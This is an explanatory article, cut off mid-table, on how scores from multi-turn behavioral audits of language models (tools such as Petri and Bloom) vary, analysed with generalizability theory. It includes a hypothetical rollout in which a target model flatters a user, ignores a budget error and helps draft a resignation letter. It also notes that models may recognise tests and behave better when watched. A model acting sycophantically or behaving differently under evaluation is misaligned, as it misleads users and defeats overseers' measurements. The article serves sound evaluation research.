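# Sources of variance in multi-turn behavioral audits of language models

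## What a multi-turn behavioral audit is and why its result varies

A behavioral audit of a language model tests how the model acts rather than what it knows. The auditor places the model in situations that might draw out unwanted conduct, such as flattering users, lying to them or helping with a crime, and then grades what the model did. The audit is multi-turn when each test is a conversation of several exchanges. Developers use these audits to look for problems before they release a model, and they report the findings in the system card published with it (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*). A person can hold the conversation, but increasingly a second language model does, and often a third grades the result.

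Two runs of the same audit on the same model can give different results. How much they differ matters because people mostly use audits to compare models, such as a new release with the old one or one company's model with another's. If a score can move by two points with no change in the model, a two-point gap between models may not reflect a real difference in their behavior.

### How an automated audit runs

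Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is a widely used example. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI company.

Petri assigns three roles. The target is the model under audit. The auditor is the model that talks to the target, playing the user and simulating any surroundings the test requires. The grader, which Petri's documentation calls the judge, scores the finished conversation.

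Each audit begins with a scenario, a written instruction to the auditor that is often no longer than a paragraph. (Petri's term is "seed instruction", which is unrelated to the random seeds used in sampling.) Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the steps that follow. The auditor plans the test and writes a system message, the standing instruction that a model receives before any user speaks to it. It also declares any tools the target may use, such as an email account, and writes the first user message. The target sees only this material. After reading the target's reply, the auditor chooses whether to send another user message, change the tools, or make up a result for a tool the target has tried to use. No real code runs, so if the target asks to open a mailbox, the auditor writes the emails. This repeats until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches a limit, by default 30 turns.

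The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The target keeps no trace of what came after, but the auditor still has the abandoned branch in its context and can try a softer or cleverer approach. A transcript with rollbacks is therefore a tree of conversations, and the grader reads all the branches, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*. This complicates measurement, and Ahlqvist and colleagues turned rollbacks off so that each transcript would hold one conversation.

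At the end, the grader scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a set of dimensions and cites particular messages to support its scores. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions and more than 170 built-in scenarios. Most dimensions describe the target's conduct, but a few describe the quality of the audit: whether the auditor set up a coherent situation, whether the conversation became repetitive, and whether the setting was plausible. Meridian Labs advises users to check these first, because the target's scores are uninformative if the audit failed.

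### One scenario, two scores

In a hypothetical audit for sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, the auditor plays a user who is about to leave a salaried job to open a café. The auditor shows the target a budget with a yearly profit of $20,000, but the budget lists one month's rent, $3,000, as the rent for the whole year. Correcting the error turns the profit into a loss of $13,000. The auditor tests whether the target will endorse the plan anyway.

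In one complete conversation, or rollout, the target first points out that the $3,000 rent looks like a monthly figure and works through the consequence. The auditor, in character, objects that a friend in the trade has already checked the numbers. The target repeats the arithmetic and suggests reading the lease before resigning. The grader gives a sycophancy score of 2 out of 10.

In another rollout, the auditor happens to open with the same message, but the target starts by congratulating the user on a careful budget and mentions the rent only in its last sentence, as something worth double-checking. The auditor responds to the warm tone by writing as a thrilled user who plans to resign on Friday and would like help with the resignation letter. The target writes the letter. A few turns later it is suggesting names for the café and neither of them mentions the rent anymore, and the grader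 gives this rollout a 7.

The scenario, the three models and all their settings were the same in both.

### Where the variation comes from

The split began with sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. The sampling seed is the random draw that determines which tokens are chosen. In the café example, different draws led to a sentence about rent in one rollout and a compliment in the other.

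Making the draw repeatable is hard. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always takes the top one. Hosted models still vary at zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Computers round their sums, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which the user can neither see nor control. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can determine which one the model picks. Some providers have offered a seed setting, but OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and Microsoft describes its own version as a best effort. Other controls are disappearing. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores the temperature setting altogether, according to OpenRouter's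 *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An outside auditor usually can't make the draw repeatable, and in an automated audit the auditor and grader models are sampling too.

The conversation path is the sequence of messages in a rollout. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) notes that even with fixed inputs, a free-form conversation can run differently each time and end in a different verdict. This happens because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. The target's compliment changed what the auditor wrote, and both messages then changed the probabilities of everything the target wrote afterwards. In a test made of separate questions, an unlucky choice of words spoils only one answer, because the next question starts afresh.

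A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a conversation has ten replies, each of which either corrects the user or gives in, and both are equally likely overall. If the replies were independent, the share that give in would vary between rollouts with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.16. Now suppose the first reply is equally likely to go either way, and each later reply has a 90% chance of doing the same as the one before it. The average share is still one half, but the standard deviation rises to 0.37, and in nearly four rollouts in ten, all ten replies are of the same kind. Ten replies from one conversation then provide less information about the average than two independent replies would. Real conversations can also become more alike again, for instance if the user returns to the budget, so an early difference may fade as well as grow.

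How much the final outcome can vary between runs depends on the scenario. If the outcome is yes or no, and yes has probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%. A target that nearly always corrects the rent will do so across many different conversations, but when the target is about equally likely to correct it or not, a single phrase can change the outcome.

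Probe wording is the way a scenario or question is phrased, which can vary without changing its meaning. "Can you look over this budget?" and "Please review the budget below" ask for the same thing, but "I'm so proud of this budget, what do you think?" adds emotional pressure, which is part of what a sycophancy test is about. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) similarly requires that variants of a prompt measure the same construct and keep the task, content and answer format fixed. In a Petri audit, a researcher can rephrase the scenario, and the auditor also writes its own messages afresh in every rollout. Unless someone fixes the text of those messages, changes in their wording are hard to separate from changes in the conversation path.

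The grader adds variation after the conversation ends. Another grader might give the second café transcript a 5 because the target did mention the rent, and the same grader might change its score on a second reading. This source is unusually easy to isolate because Petri can rescore a saved transcript without running the conversation again.

Model version differs from the other sources of variance because an audit is normally meant to detect differences between versions. It becomes a nuisance when a provider changes the system behind a model's name without announcing it. Microsoft supplies a "fingerprint" with each response so that users can watch for such changes. An audit that runs for several weeks without checking for them could average results from two systems and report them as one.

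Results in real audits also vary with the choice of scenario and the auditor. A model that corrects a budget may still praise a bad novel, so a sycophancy score depends on which situations the test includes. One auditor model may play the café owner as stubborn, while another may give up at the first objection. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* names a weak auditor as the most common cause of disappointing audits. Auditors also have to make up whatever the scenario leaves out. When Petri's developers revised its scenarios for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), they saw that vague instructions often led the auditor to invent implausible details, so they added background to leave it less freedom.

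These sources also interact, as when a grader is strict only about certain scenarios. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, divides the total variance among the individual sources and their interactions.

### Random variation and bias

Rerunning an audit helps with only some of this. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard terms of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error, or bias, as the part that stays constant or varies predictably.

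Averaging over more rollouts reduces random error at a known rate. If the scores of single rollouts have standard deviation σ, the mean of n independent rollouts has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. With a standard deviation of 2 points on the ten-point scale, 4 rollouts give a standard error of 1 point, 16 give 0.5 and 100 give 0.2.

A grader that marks every transcript one point too harshly makes all of those averages one point too high. Other fields have the same problem. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, a US government primer on diet questionnaires, warns that repeat measures cannot reduce a systematic error.

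Whether a source of variance counts as random or systematic depends partly on the design of the audit. A single grader's harshness is constant across the audit, but with ten graders individual harshness partly averages out, leaving the tendency they share. The same applies to wording and auditors. This is easy to miss because, as Messing shows, adding test items doesn't reduce the variation from the choice of prompt or grader, yet the usual confidence interval narrows with every item. On the numbers above, four hundred rollouts of the café scenario under a single grader would have a standard error of only 0.1, even though a different grader might have moved the average by a full point.

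Changing the grader does not remove some biases. If the target recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than it would with a real customer, every rollout may err in the same direction and the scores may agree closely. Such agreement shows that the measurements are reliable, meaning consistent when repeated, but not that they are valid, meaning correct. Messing notes that researchers need evidence from outside the audit to check validity.

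### Three claims an audit may make

How much any of this matters depends on what the audit is supposed to establish.

An absolute rate, such as a model giving in to a mistaken user in 12% of conversations, is the hardest claim to support. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) designed *Bloom*, a companion tool to Petri, to produce such rates. It generates many scenarios for one behavior and reports the share of rollouts that score at least 7 out of 10. Such a rate needs enough rollouts to average out chance, a grader that places the threshold of 7 correctly, and a defensible set of scenarios. A grader that scored one point higher would count every 6 as a 7. Anthropic cautions that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because the absolute values depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly elicit the behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. Adding fifty scenarios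 with no opening for flattery would lower a model's average sycophancy score even if the model had not changed. NIST, the US standards institute, asks evaluators to clarify whether a score describes performance on a fixed set of test items or on the wider population those items represent. A rate for the wider population carries extra uncertainty because the scenarios are only a sample of it.

A ranking requires only the differences between models to be stable, so an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. If two models deserve scores of a and c and the grader adds b to both, the difference is still (a + b) − (c + b) = a − c. This is why Meridian Labs advises looking at differences between runs and keeping the scoring rubric unchanged. The error does not cancel if it differs between models, for example because the grader favors one model's style or because one model recognizes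 tests more often than another. Ranking models with similar scores also requires precise averages. If two independent averages each have a standard error of 0.2, their difference has a standard error of 0.28, so a gap of 0.3 points between adjacent models could easily reverse in the next run.

A single transcript can be enough to show that a behavior exists, and Anthropic treats individual positive findings as informative apart from any summary score. For such a finding to hold, a second grader or a person should agree that the target did what the first grader reported, and that the situation was a fair test. It helps if others can elicit the behavior again, even at a different rate. Showing that a behavior is absent is much harder, because a behavior that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of never appearing in a hundred.

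The claim also determines how to combine repeated runs. Petri averages them by default, which suits a rate or a ranking, but it can instead report the maximum, which suits a search for the worst case. The maximum can only stay level or rise as runs accumulate, so the maximum of twenty runs is not comparable with the maximum of five. An auditor that uses rollback to retry until the target shows a behavior is good at finding out whether the behavior can occur, but the resulting score is not the rate at which an ordinary user would see it. Gupta and colleagues left rollback out of Bloom and recommended Petri for exploration and Bloom for measurement. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) recounts, however, that Petri began as a way to find harmful behavior and later became part of tools for estimating how often it occurs.

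## The theory: splitting an audit score into variance components

Generalizability theory estimates how much a score depends on the conditions of measurement. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and their colleagues developed it for psychological and educational tests. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) covers the case in which two features of a test vary at once, and the 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* presents the full theory. Richard Shavelson and Noreen Webb wrote a short primer in 1991, and Robert Brennan wrote a longer treatment in 2001. Most of their examples concern people taking tests, but the algebra is the same for language models.

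### One error term or several

The older approach, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, X = T + E. If a model gets a 7 for sycophancy in the café scenario, E combines the effects of an unlucky first token, a harsh grader and an unrepresentative scenario. Generalizability theory splits E into separate terms, X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, and estimates the variance of each.

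Separate terms are useful because each kind of error needs its own remedy. Brennan's 1992 teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, uses an invented writing test in which everyone answers three essay prompts and two raters score every essay. The test's reliability is 0.74. The classical formula for lengthening a test predicts that six prompts would raise this to 0.85, but the correct figure is 0.82. The formula assumes that doubling the prompts halves all the error, but the raters' share doesn't shrink because there are still only two raters.

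*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes a study that resembles a multi-turn audit. Two interviewers separately questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84. The raters' disagreements about particular survivors added only 0.27, but differences between interviewers in what they drew out of particular survivors added 1.82. The overall reliability of 0.56 shows that the scores were not very reliable, but it takes the separate components to see that a better scoring guide would have helped very little. Because each interviewer met each survivor only once, the 1.82 mixes the effect of the interviewer's manner with the effect of the course that one interview happened to take. The same problem arises with conversation paths in an audit.

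### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is whatever the study is meant to tell apart, usually models or model versions in an audit. A facet is a set of similar conditions under which the measurement could be made, such as scenarios, wordings or graders.

The analyst chooses the object of measurement, and that choice varies across studies of language models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that models recommend, computes a coefficient for telling prompts apart. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, the manual for a statistics package, takes the task as the object and counts differences between models as error. A high coefficient from either kind of analysis does not show that the same data can rank models, so it helps to check which variance is in the numerator before comparing published coefficients.

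The universe of generalization is all the conditions the investigator would accept in place of the ones used. A model's universe score is its average over those conditions. This score replaces the classical true score, and Cronbach and colleagues concluded that reliability "resolves into a question of accuracy of generalization". The investigator has to define the universe. Brennan notes that one researcher might accept only college instructors with doctorates as raters, while another wants high school teachers. Both choices are valid, but the results describe different things. Similarly, one sycophancy audit might cover only business advice, while another covers any conversation in which a user could want praise.

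Two facets are crossed when every condition of one meets every condition of the other, as when all graders score all transcripts. One facet is nested in another when each of its conditions belongs to a single condition of the other. A facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger universe of conditions, and fixed if every repetition of the study would use the same ones.

A G study (generalizability study) first collects scores under varied conditions and estimates the variance due to each facet and each combination of facets. A D study (decision study) then uses those estimates to predict how precise some other design would be. Brennan recommends a fully crossed G study with many conditions per facet, because an analyst can use crossed data to estimate the variance components of a nested design, but not the reverse.

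### The score equation for an audit

Suppose an audit puts several models through the same scenarios, and every grader scores every transcript. Each scenario comes in several wordings, and each model has several conversations, or rollouts, from each wording. Models, scenarios and graders are then crossed. Wordings are nested in scenarios, because each wording, such as a rephrased request to check a café budget, belongs to only one scenario. Rollouts are nested in the combination of model, scenario and wording, because each rollout belongs to only one combination.

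Write m for model, s for scenario, w for wording, r for rollout and g for grader, and read the colon as "within". The score that one grader gives one transcript is then

X = μ + m + s + w:s + g + ms + mg + sg + m(w:s) + g(w:s) + msg + mg(w:s) + r:msw + residual

Here μ is the average over all models and conditions, and every other term is a departure from what the simpler terms predict. The table explains each of these terms and gives an invented variance for it, assuming scores on a ten-point scale.

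| Term | What it represents | Variance (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| m | Some models score higher than others on average | 0.60 |
| s | Some scenarios draw higher scores from all models | 1.50 |
| ms | A model scores unusually high or low in a particular scenario | 0.90 |
| w:s | One phrasing of a scenario draws higher scores from all models | 0.10 |
| m(w:s) | A phrasing affects some models more than others | 0.20 |
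| r:msw | Conversations from identical starting material turn out differently | 1.20 |
| g | Some graders give higher scores to everything | 0.15 |
| mg | A grader gives higher scores to particular models | 0.05 |
| residual | Graders disagree about particular transcripts, plus anything unexplained | 0.40 |
| sg, g(w:s), msg, mg(w:s) | A grader reacts to particular scenarios or wordings, or to a model's behavior in them | 0 |

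The theory assumes that these effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The total is 5.10, and differences between models account for 0.60 of it, or about 12%. Most of the variance in a single score in this invented audit therefore comes from sources other than the models' general levels of sycophancy. The zeros in the last row simplify the arithmetic, but a real grader may well be strict about some scenarios and lenient about others.

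The auditor does not appear in the equation because the design uses only one, but it still influences the scores. If this auditor is good at wearing down one model in particular, the effect is included in that model's average and looks like a property of the model. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this "the problem of one". With a single condition of a facet, an analyst can't separate the facet's effects from others, and the resulting reliability figures are biased. The same applies to the other facets during the G study. The analyst can't distinguish a model's reaction to a wording from chance if there is only one rollout per cell, or the grader's taste from the quality of the conversation if there is only one grader.

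### Estimating components from a table of scores

A small table, also with invented numbers, is enough to show the estimation. Three models each have one conversation in each of four scenarios, and one grader scores all 12 conversations.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Model C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
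| Average | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The first step is to compute a mean square, a measure of spread, for each source.

- Models: their averages differ from the overall average by −1, 0 and 1. The squares add up to 2. Multiplying by the four scenarios and dividing by the number of models minus one gives 4 × 2 / 2 = 4.
- Scenarios: their averages differ from the overall average by −2, 0, 0 and 2, which gives 3 × 8 / 3 = 8.
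- What is left over: the averages predict 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 for model A in scenario 1, but it scored 3, so 1 is left over. The squares of all twelve leftovers add up to 12. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives 2.

Even identical models would have somewhat different averages, because each average rests on only four scores. The expected mean square for models is therefore the leftover variance plus four times the true variance between models. Subtracting the leftover variance from the mean square and dividing by four gives an estimated variance between models of (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. The same method gives (8 − 2) / 3 = 2 for scenarios. The leftover variance of 2 combines the model-by-scenario interaction with chance variation between rollouts and everything else that the table can't separate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that telling an interaction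 from noise requires repeated trials in the same cell.

Swapping the scores of models A and C in scenario 1, so that A has the 5 and C has the 3, leaves the scenario averages the same but changes the model averages to 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The mean square for models drops to 1, the leftover mean square rises to 3, and the estimated variance between models is (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5. The estimate can be negative, even though a variance can't, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers, and it often will be when the true variance is small. Shavelson and Webb add that a negative estimate may mean that the score equation is wrong.

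Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero and using that zero in any later formula that contains the component. Researchers still do this, for example in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring. This biases the estimates because it removes errors in one direction and keeps those in the other. Bayesian methods rule out negative values from the start. Restricted maximum likelihood, which Messing and *The Dice Roll Method* use, can return a value of exactly zero, and Messing asks researchers to report such zeros openly. With few models or scenarios, a zero usually means that the data were too limited to detect the component, so it is weak evidence that the component is absent.

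Positive estimates from small tables are no more trustworthy. The first estimate, 0.5, has a standard error of about 1.04 under a formula in Shavelson and Webb. They call estimating variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. In simulations by Smith that they review, the estimated variance between objects remained very uncertain with fewer than 800 observations, and stable estimates for the facets needed at least eight conditions of each. An audit with three graders therefore has far too few to estimate its grader component stably, however many transcripts they score.

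### Relative and absolute error

Once we have the variance components, we can calculate the precision of a planned audit by dividing each component by the number of separate conditions over which the audit averages it. Suppose the audit with the invented components has 20 scenarios, each with one wording and one rollout per model, and a single grader scores everything.

For a ranking, only the terms that involve the model matter, because anything that raises all models equally cancels out. The relative error variance is

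0.90/20 + 0.20/20 + 1.20/20 + 0.05/1 + 0.40/20 = 0.185

The generalizability coefficient is the variance between models divided by itself plus this error: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.185) = 0.76.

For an absolute claim, such as whether a model stays below a pass mark of 4, scenario difficulty and grader harshness also matter. They add 1.50/20 + 0.10/20 + 0.15/1 = 0.230 to the error variance, so the absolute error variance is 0.415. The dependability coefficient is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.415) = 0.59.

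A component's size is a poor guide to how much error it will contribute. The model-by-grader component is the smallest nonzero one in the table, but it contributes more than a quarter of the relative error because only one grader scored everything. The scenario component is the largest, but averaging over 20 scenarios reduces its contribution to the absolute error to 0.075, half that of the single grader's harshness.

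The coefficients are also easier to interpret when converted back into points. A relative error variance of 0.185 corresponds to a standard error of 0.43 points for one model's score and 0.61 points for the difference between two. A gap between two models would have to reach about 1.2 points to be clearly distinguishable from error. The true gaps in this example have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so even with a coefficient of 0.76, the audit would fail to distinguish many pairs of models.

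The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If the audit compared successive versions of one model, and the variance between them was 0.15 instead of 0.60, the same error would give a coefficient of 0.45. Adding one model that scores far worse than the others would raise the coefficient without making any score more precise.

Scenario difficulty also cancels out of the relative error only if the design is crossed, meaning that every model faces the same scenarios. If a developer tested last year's model on one set of scenarios and this year's on another, the difference between their average scores would include the difference in difficulty between the sets. NCME shows that when each object of measurement has its own test items, the relative error is as large as the absolute error.

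### Separating the seed from the path

The rollout component covers everything that makes two conversations from the same starting material end differently. It would be useful to know how much of it comes from the early conversation and how much from chance in the later replies. The early conversation also depends on random draws by the target and the auditor, so in practice this means separating the draws made before some turn t from those made after it.

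This takes a branching experiment. A researcher runs a number of conversations up to turn t and saves each one as a prefix. From every prefix the researcher then samples several continuations to the end, with fresh draws each time, and has all of them graded. The law of total variance divides the variance of the final score Y given the prefix H:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | H)] + Var(E[Y | H])

The first part is the average variance among continuations of the same prefix, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes arises after turn t. The second part is the variance of the average outcome across prefixes, which measures how much was already determined by turn t. Messing uses the same identity to track variance through a chain of models, each working on the previous model's output.

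The estimation is the same as in the small table. Suppose a researcher takes one model, scenario and wording from the invented audit and samples five continuations from each of ten prefixes, with one grader. The variance within prefixes is 1.20, and the variance of the ten prefix averages is 0.64. Part of the 0.64 arises because each average rests on only five conversations, so the between-prefix variance is 0.64 − 1.20/5 = 0.40. The within-prefix variance includes the residual of 0.40 from grading, which a second grader would help to identify. Subtracting that residual leaves 0.80 for the draws after turn t. Adding the between-prefix 0.40, which is the variance from the path before turn t, gives the rollout component of 1.20.

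Ordinary reruns can't separate the variance within a prefix from the variance between prefixes, because each rerun produces a new prefix and continues it only once. Scores of 2, 7, 3 and 6 might come from conversations whose openings determined the score, or from conversations whose openings left it undecided. Running the audit a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of the total variance, but still wouldn't show how much comes from each source.

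For the experiment to work, the researcher has to restore both the auditor's and the target's contexts to what they were at turn t. Petri's rollbacks aren't enough, because they leave the abandoned branches in the auditor's context, so the draws aren't independent. The prefixes also have to come from ordinary runs, in the proportions in which those runs produce them. If the researcher picks five friendly openings and five hostile ones because they look interesting, the between-prefix variance reflects that selection.

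The split also depends on t. Before the first message there is no path, so all the variance is within-prefix. After the last message the transcript is complete, and only the grading can still vary. The share due to the path never falls as t increases, because a longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one.

In the earlier invented conversation of ten replies, where each reply has a 90% chance of repeating the one before, the path up to the first reply accounts for 37% of the variance in the share of replies that give in. That rises to 61% by the third reply, 80% by the fifth and 97% by the eighth. A claim that the path explains most of the variation in an audit therefore means little unless we know at which turn the researcher made the cut. Repeating the experiment with cuts at several turns is more informative, because a sudden rise in the path's share would show where conversations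 tend to be decided.

### Pass/fail outcomes

The score equation adds up effects on a numerical scale, but many audits record only whether a behavior occurred. Bloom, for example, counts the rollouts that score at least 7. One objection to the theory is that effects on a probability can't simply add up. A scenario that raises one model's failure rate by 20 points can't do the same for a model that already fails 95% of the time. The chance variation isn't constant either, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

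Two models are common for binary outcomes. A linear probability model codes the outcomes as 0 and 1 and decomposes them like any other score. A logit model works with the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added without producing probabilities below 0 or above 1.

The choice of scale can greatly change the result. In an experiment by Messing, three grader models classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Disagreement between graders about particular responses made up 44.2% of the variance on the probability scale and 87.0% on the log-odds scale, while the share from random variation between repeated calls fell from 28.5% to 1.8%.

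Both analyses used the same data. Log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%. An increase from 94% to 97% is a change of 0.72 in log-odds, while an increase from 50% to 53% is a change of only 0.12. The logit model also fixes the chance variation of a single outcome at π²/3, or about 3.3, so chance variation's share of the total shrinks when the other components grow on the log-odds scale.

Each percentage holds only on its own scale. An audit that reports a failure rate needs its error in percentage points, which the linear model gives directly. The linear model also fits the D-study formulas, which average scores rather than log-odds. Messing uses it for this reason, considers it adequate when rates lie between about 30% and 70%, and recommends a logit model as a check outside that range. In the safety experiment, grader disagreement was the largest component on both scales, so the advice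 to use several graders didn't depend on the choice of scale. The percentages, however, do not carry over to audits with other failure rates. This limitation will apply to many audits, because unwanted behavior is often rare in them.

Scores from 1 to 10 raise a milder version of the problem, because averaging them treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. Stanford AIMS Lab considers averaging usually defensible when a scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced levels. But if nearly all transcripts score 1 and a few score 8, the scale works much like pass/fail and needs the same care as pass/fail scores.

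### Whether hand-picked conditions can count as random

The other difficulty is that the formulas treat scenarios and graders as random samples from a universe, but nobody draws them at random. The psychologist Jane Loevinger made this objection to psychological testing in 1965. She argued that test developers choose items by expert judgment, and that a random sample requires a population that someone could at least in principle list. No such list exists for situations that might lead a model to flatter, or for possible graders.

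Shavelson and Webb reply with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. A facet can count as random if swapping the study's conditions for others from the universe wouldn't change what anyone would expect of the results. Whether scenarios count as random then depends on whether they differ systematically from the ones left out, rather than on how the researcher picked them.

The reply works better for some facets than for others. Wordings that a model generates from one instruction are plausibly exchangeable with others from the same source, but they may be more alike than phrasings different people would write. This is why Messing treats his estimate of wording variance as a lower bound. Scenarios that developers wrote because they expected trouble can represent other such scenarios, but not everyday use.

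Researchers disagree about graders. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats seven AI raters as representative of a larger universe of raters. Messing treats grader models as fixed, on the ground that they are particular choices by the researcher with no meaningful population behind them. The decision affects the coefficient. When a facet is fixed, its interaction with the models no longer counts as error and becomes part of what the audit measures. In the invented audit with 20 scenarios, this gives:

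| Conditions that every repetition would share | Variance counted as real | Relative error | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.185 | 0.76 |
| Grader | 0.650 | 0.135 | 0.83 |
| Grader and scenarios | 0.695 | 0.090 | 0.89 |
| Grader, scenarios and wordings | 0.705 | 0.080 | 0.90 |

The scores are the same in every row. The higher coefficients come from narrower claims, and the claim in the last row covers only how these models behave on these exact prompts, as scored by this grader. Brennan warns that treating essay prompts as fixed rules out conclusions about other prompts. He also points out that fixing every facet makes no sense, since the error would then be zero by definition. In an audit, at least the rollouts always remain random.

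Whether to treat a facet as random or fixed should depend on the claim being made. If a developer claims that a new model is less sycophantic and would expect another competent grader to agree, graders should be treated as random, even though the available ones are few and similar. Treating them as random does not correct a bias they all share, however. For a fixed facet, Shavelson and Webb recommend reporting results for each condition separately as well as the average. They mention a study that averaged teachers' behavior over reading and mathematics lessons, which may have been misleading because teachers behave quite differently in the two.

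Random sampling is hardest to defend as an assumption about models, and also least necessary, because people usually audit particular models to learn about those models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) nevertheless treats five models as a random sample and obtains a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval covers most of the possible range because five models are too few to show how much models in general differ. A comparison of named models can avoid this problem by reporting the difference between their scores in points, with its standard error. That calculation still treats the scenarios as a sample, but it doesn't treat the models as one.

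## Studies that vary several conditions at once

A fully crossed G study, or factorial experiment, is expensive with human raters, but language models can return 50,000 short verdicts for about $12. Several such studies appeared in 2026. Their results differ on which variance component is largest, mainly because the studies varied different conditions and were designed to distinguish different things.

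### Graders and safety verdicts

The safety experiment by Messing, mentioned in the previous section, measures how much a verdict depends on the model that gives it. He took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, with which he is affiliated. Four target models answered each prompt once, and he dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. The three graders labeled every response using five wordings of the grading instruction and three temperatures, with eight repetitions of each combination, for 360 verdicts per response and 50,760 in total.

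Disagreement between graders about particular responses, the item-by-grader interaction, made up 43.9% of the variance. (The 44.2% given earlier excludes the average effects of grader and temperature from the total.) Variation between repeated calls with identical settings accounted for about 28%, and differences between the responses for about 18%. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The graders answered "safe" at nearly the same overall rate, so adjusting for each grader's general harshness would have removed very little of the disagreement.

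This experiment varied only the grading. The five wordings are versions of the instruction to the grader, and each target answered only once. The small share of variance attributed to wording therefore doesn't show how much rephrasing a probe would change a target's behavior, and the total doesn't include variance from sampling the target's responses.

The item-by-grader share jumps so far on the log-odds scale, to 87.0%, because each grader is very consistent with itself. Chance variance is fixed at about 3.3 on that scale and makes up 1.8% of the total, so the total is about 183 and the item-by-grader component about 159, a standard deviation of more than 12 in log-odds. A log-odds of 12 corresponds to a probability above 99.999%. Values this extreme can arise when a grader gives the same verdict on a response in all 120 calls, because the data then set no upper limit on the log-odds. On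 the probability scale, two graders who always contradict each other are at 0 and 1, the largest possible difference. Both percentages describe the same pattern, in which most responses get unanimous verdicts and a few divide the graders.

Mistakes by a weaker grader probably don't explain the item-by-grader component. Dropping each grader in turn left it at 33% to 45% of the variance. Messing also had nine graders, in three groups of three, score 24 of the responses. The component's share was 23.8% for the original graders, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 60.6% for three frontier models, so the strongest graders disagreed most. The exact shares are less reliable, since the original graders' share was 43.9% in the main experiment and 23.8% in this smaller one. A share estimated on one set of responses is therefore only a rough guide to the share on another.

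A further experiment suggests that unstable verdicts are also less accurate. Nine people judged whether each of 50 responses about state institutions favored one country over another, and three grader models judged the same responses under 45 combinations of settings. The models' verdicts matched the human majority every time on the third of responses where they varied least, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. The people agreed with each other only moderately, so some of these responses may have no clear answer.

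### Scoring with an answer key, a scale or a comparison

Graders add no variance when a program can check the answers. Messing gave three target models 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, using five wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Differences in difficulty between questions in the same category accounted for 43.4% of the variance in the 72,000 answers. The models also got different questions right, and this question-by-model interaction accounted for 20.6%. Repetition accounted for 19.8%, and wording on its own for 0.5%.

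The choice of wording could change the order in which these three models rank, even though the wording-by-model component is only 1.5% of the variance. An evaluation that asks all 200 questions in one wording divides the question-by-model component by 200 but does not reduce the wording-by-model component. The question-by-model component then adds an error of about 1.2 percentage points to each model's accuracy, while the wording-by-model component adds between 4 and 5, which is more than the standard deviation of the three models' averages (less than 3 points). However, five wordings and three models are too few to estimate the wording-by-model component well, and Messing found that two of the three models were not very sensitive to wording.

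The form of the score also matters. In another pair of experiments, three graders assessed the political leaning of model-written texts, either by rating them from 1 to 5 or by choosing between two texts labeled A and B. Each experiment used 54,000 calls.

| Source of variance | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items in a category | 72.4% | 13.1% |
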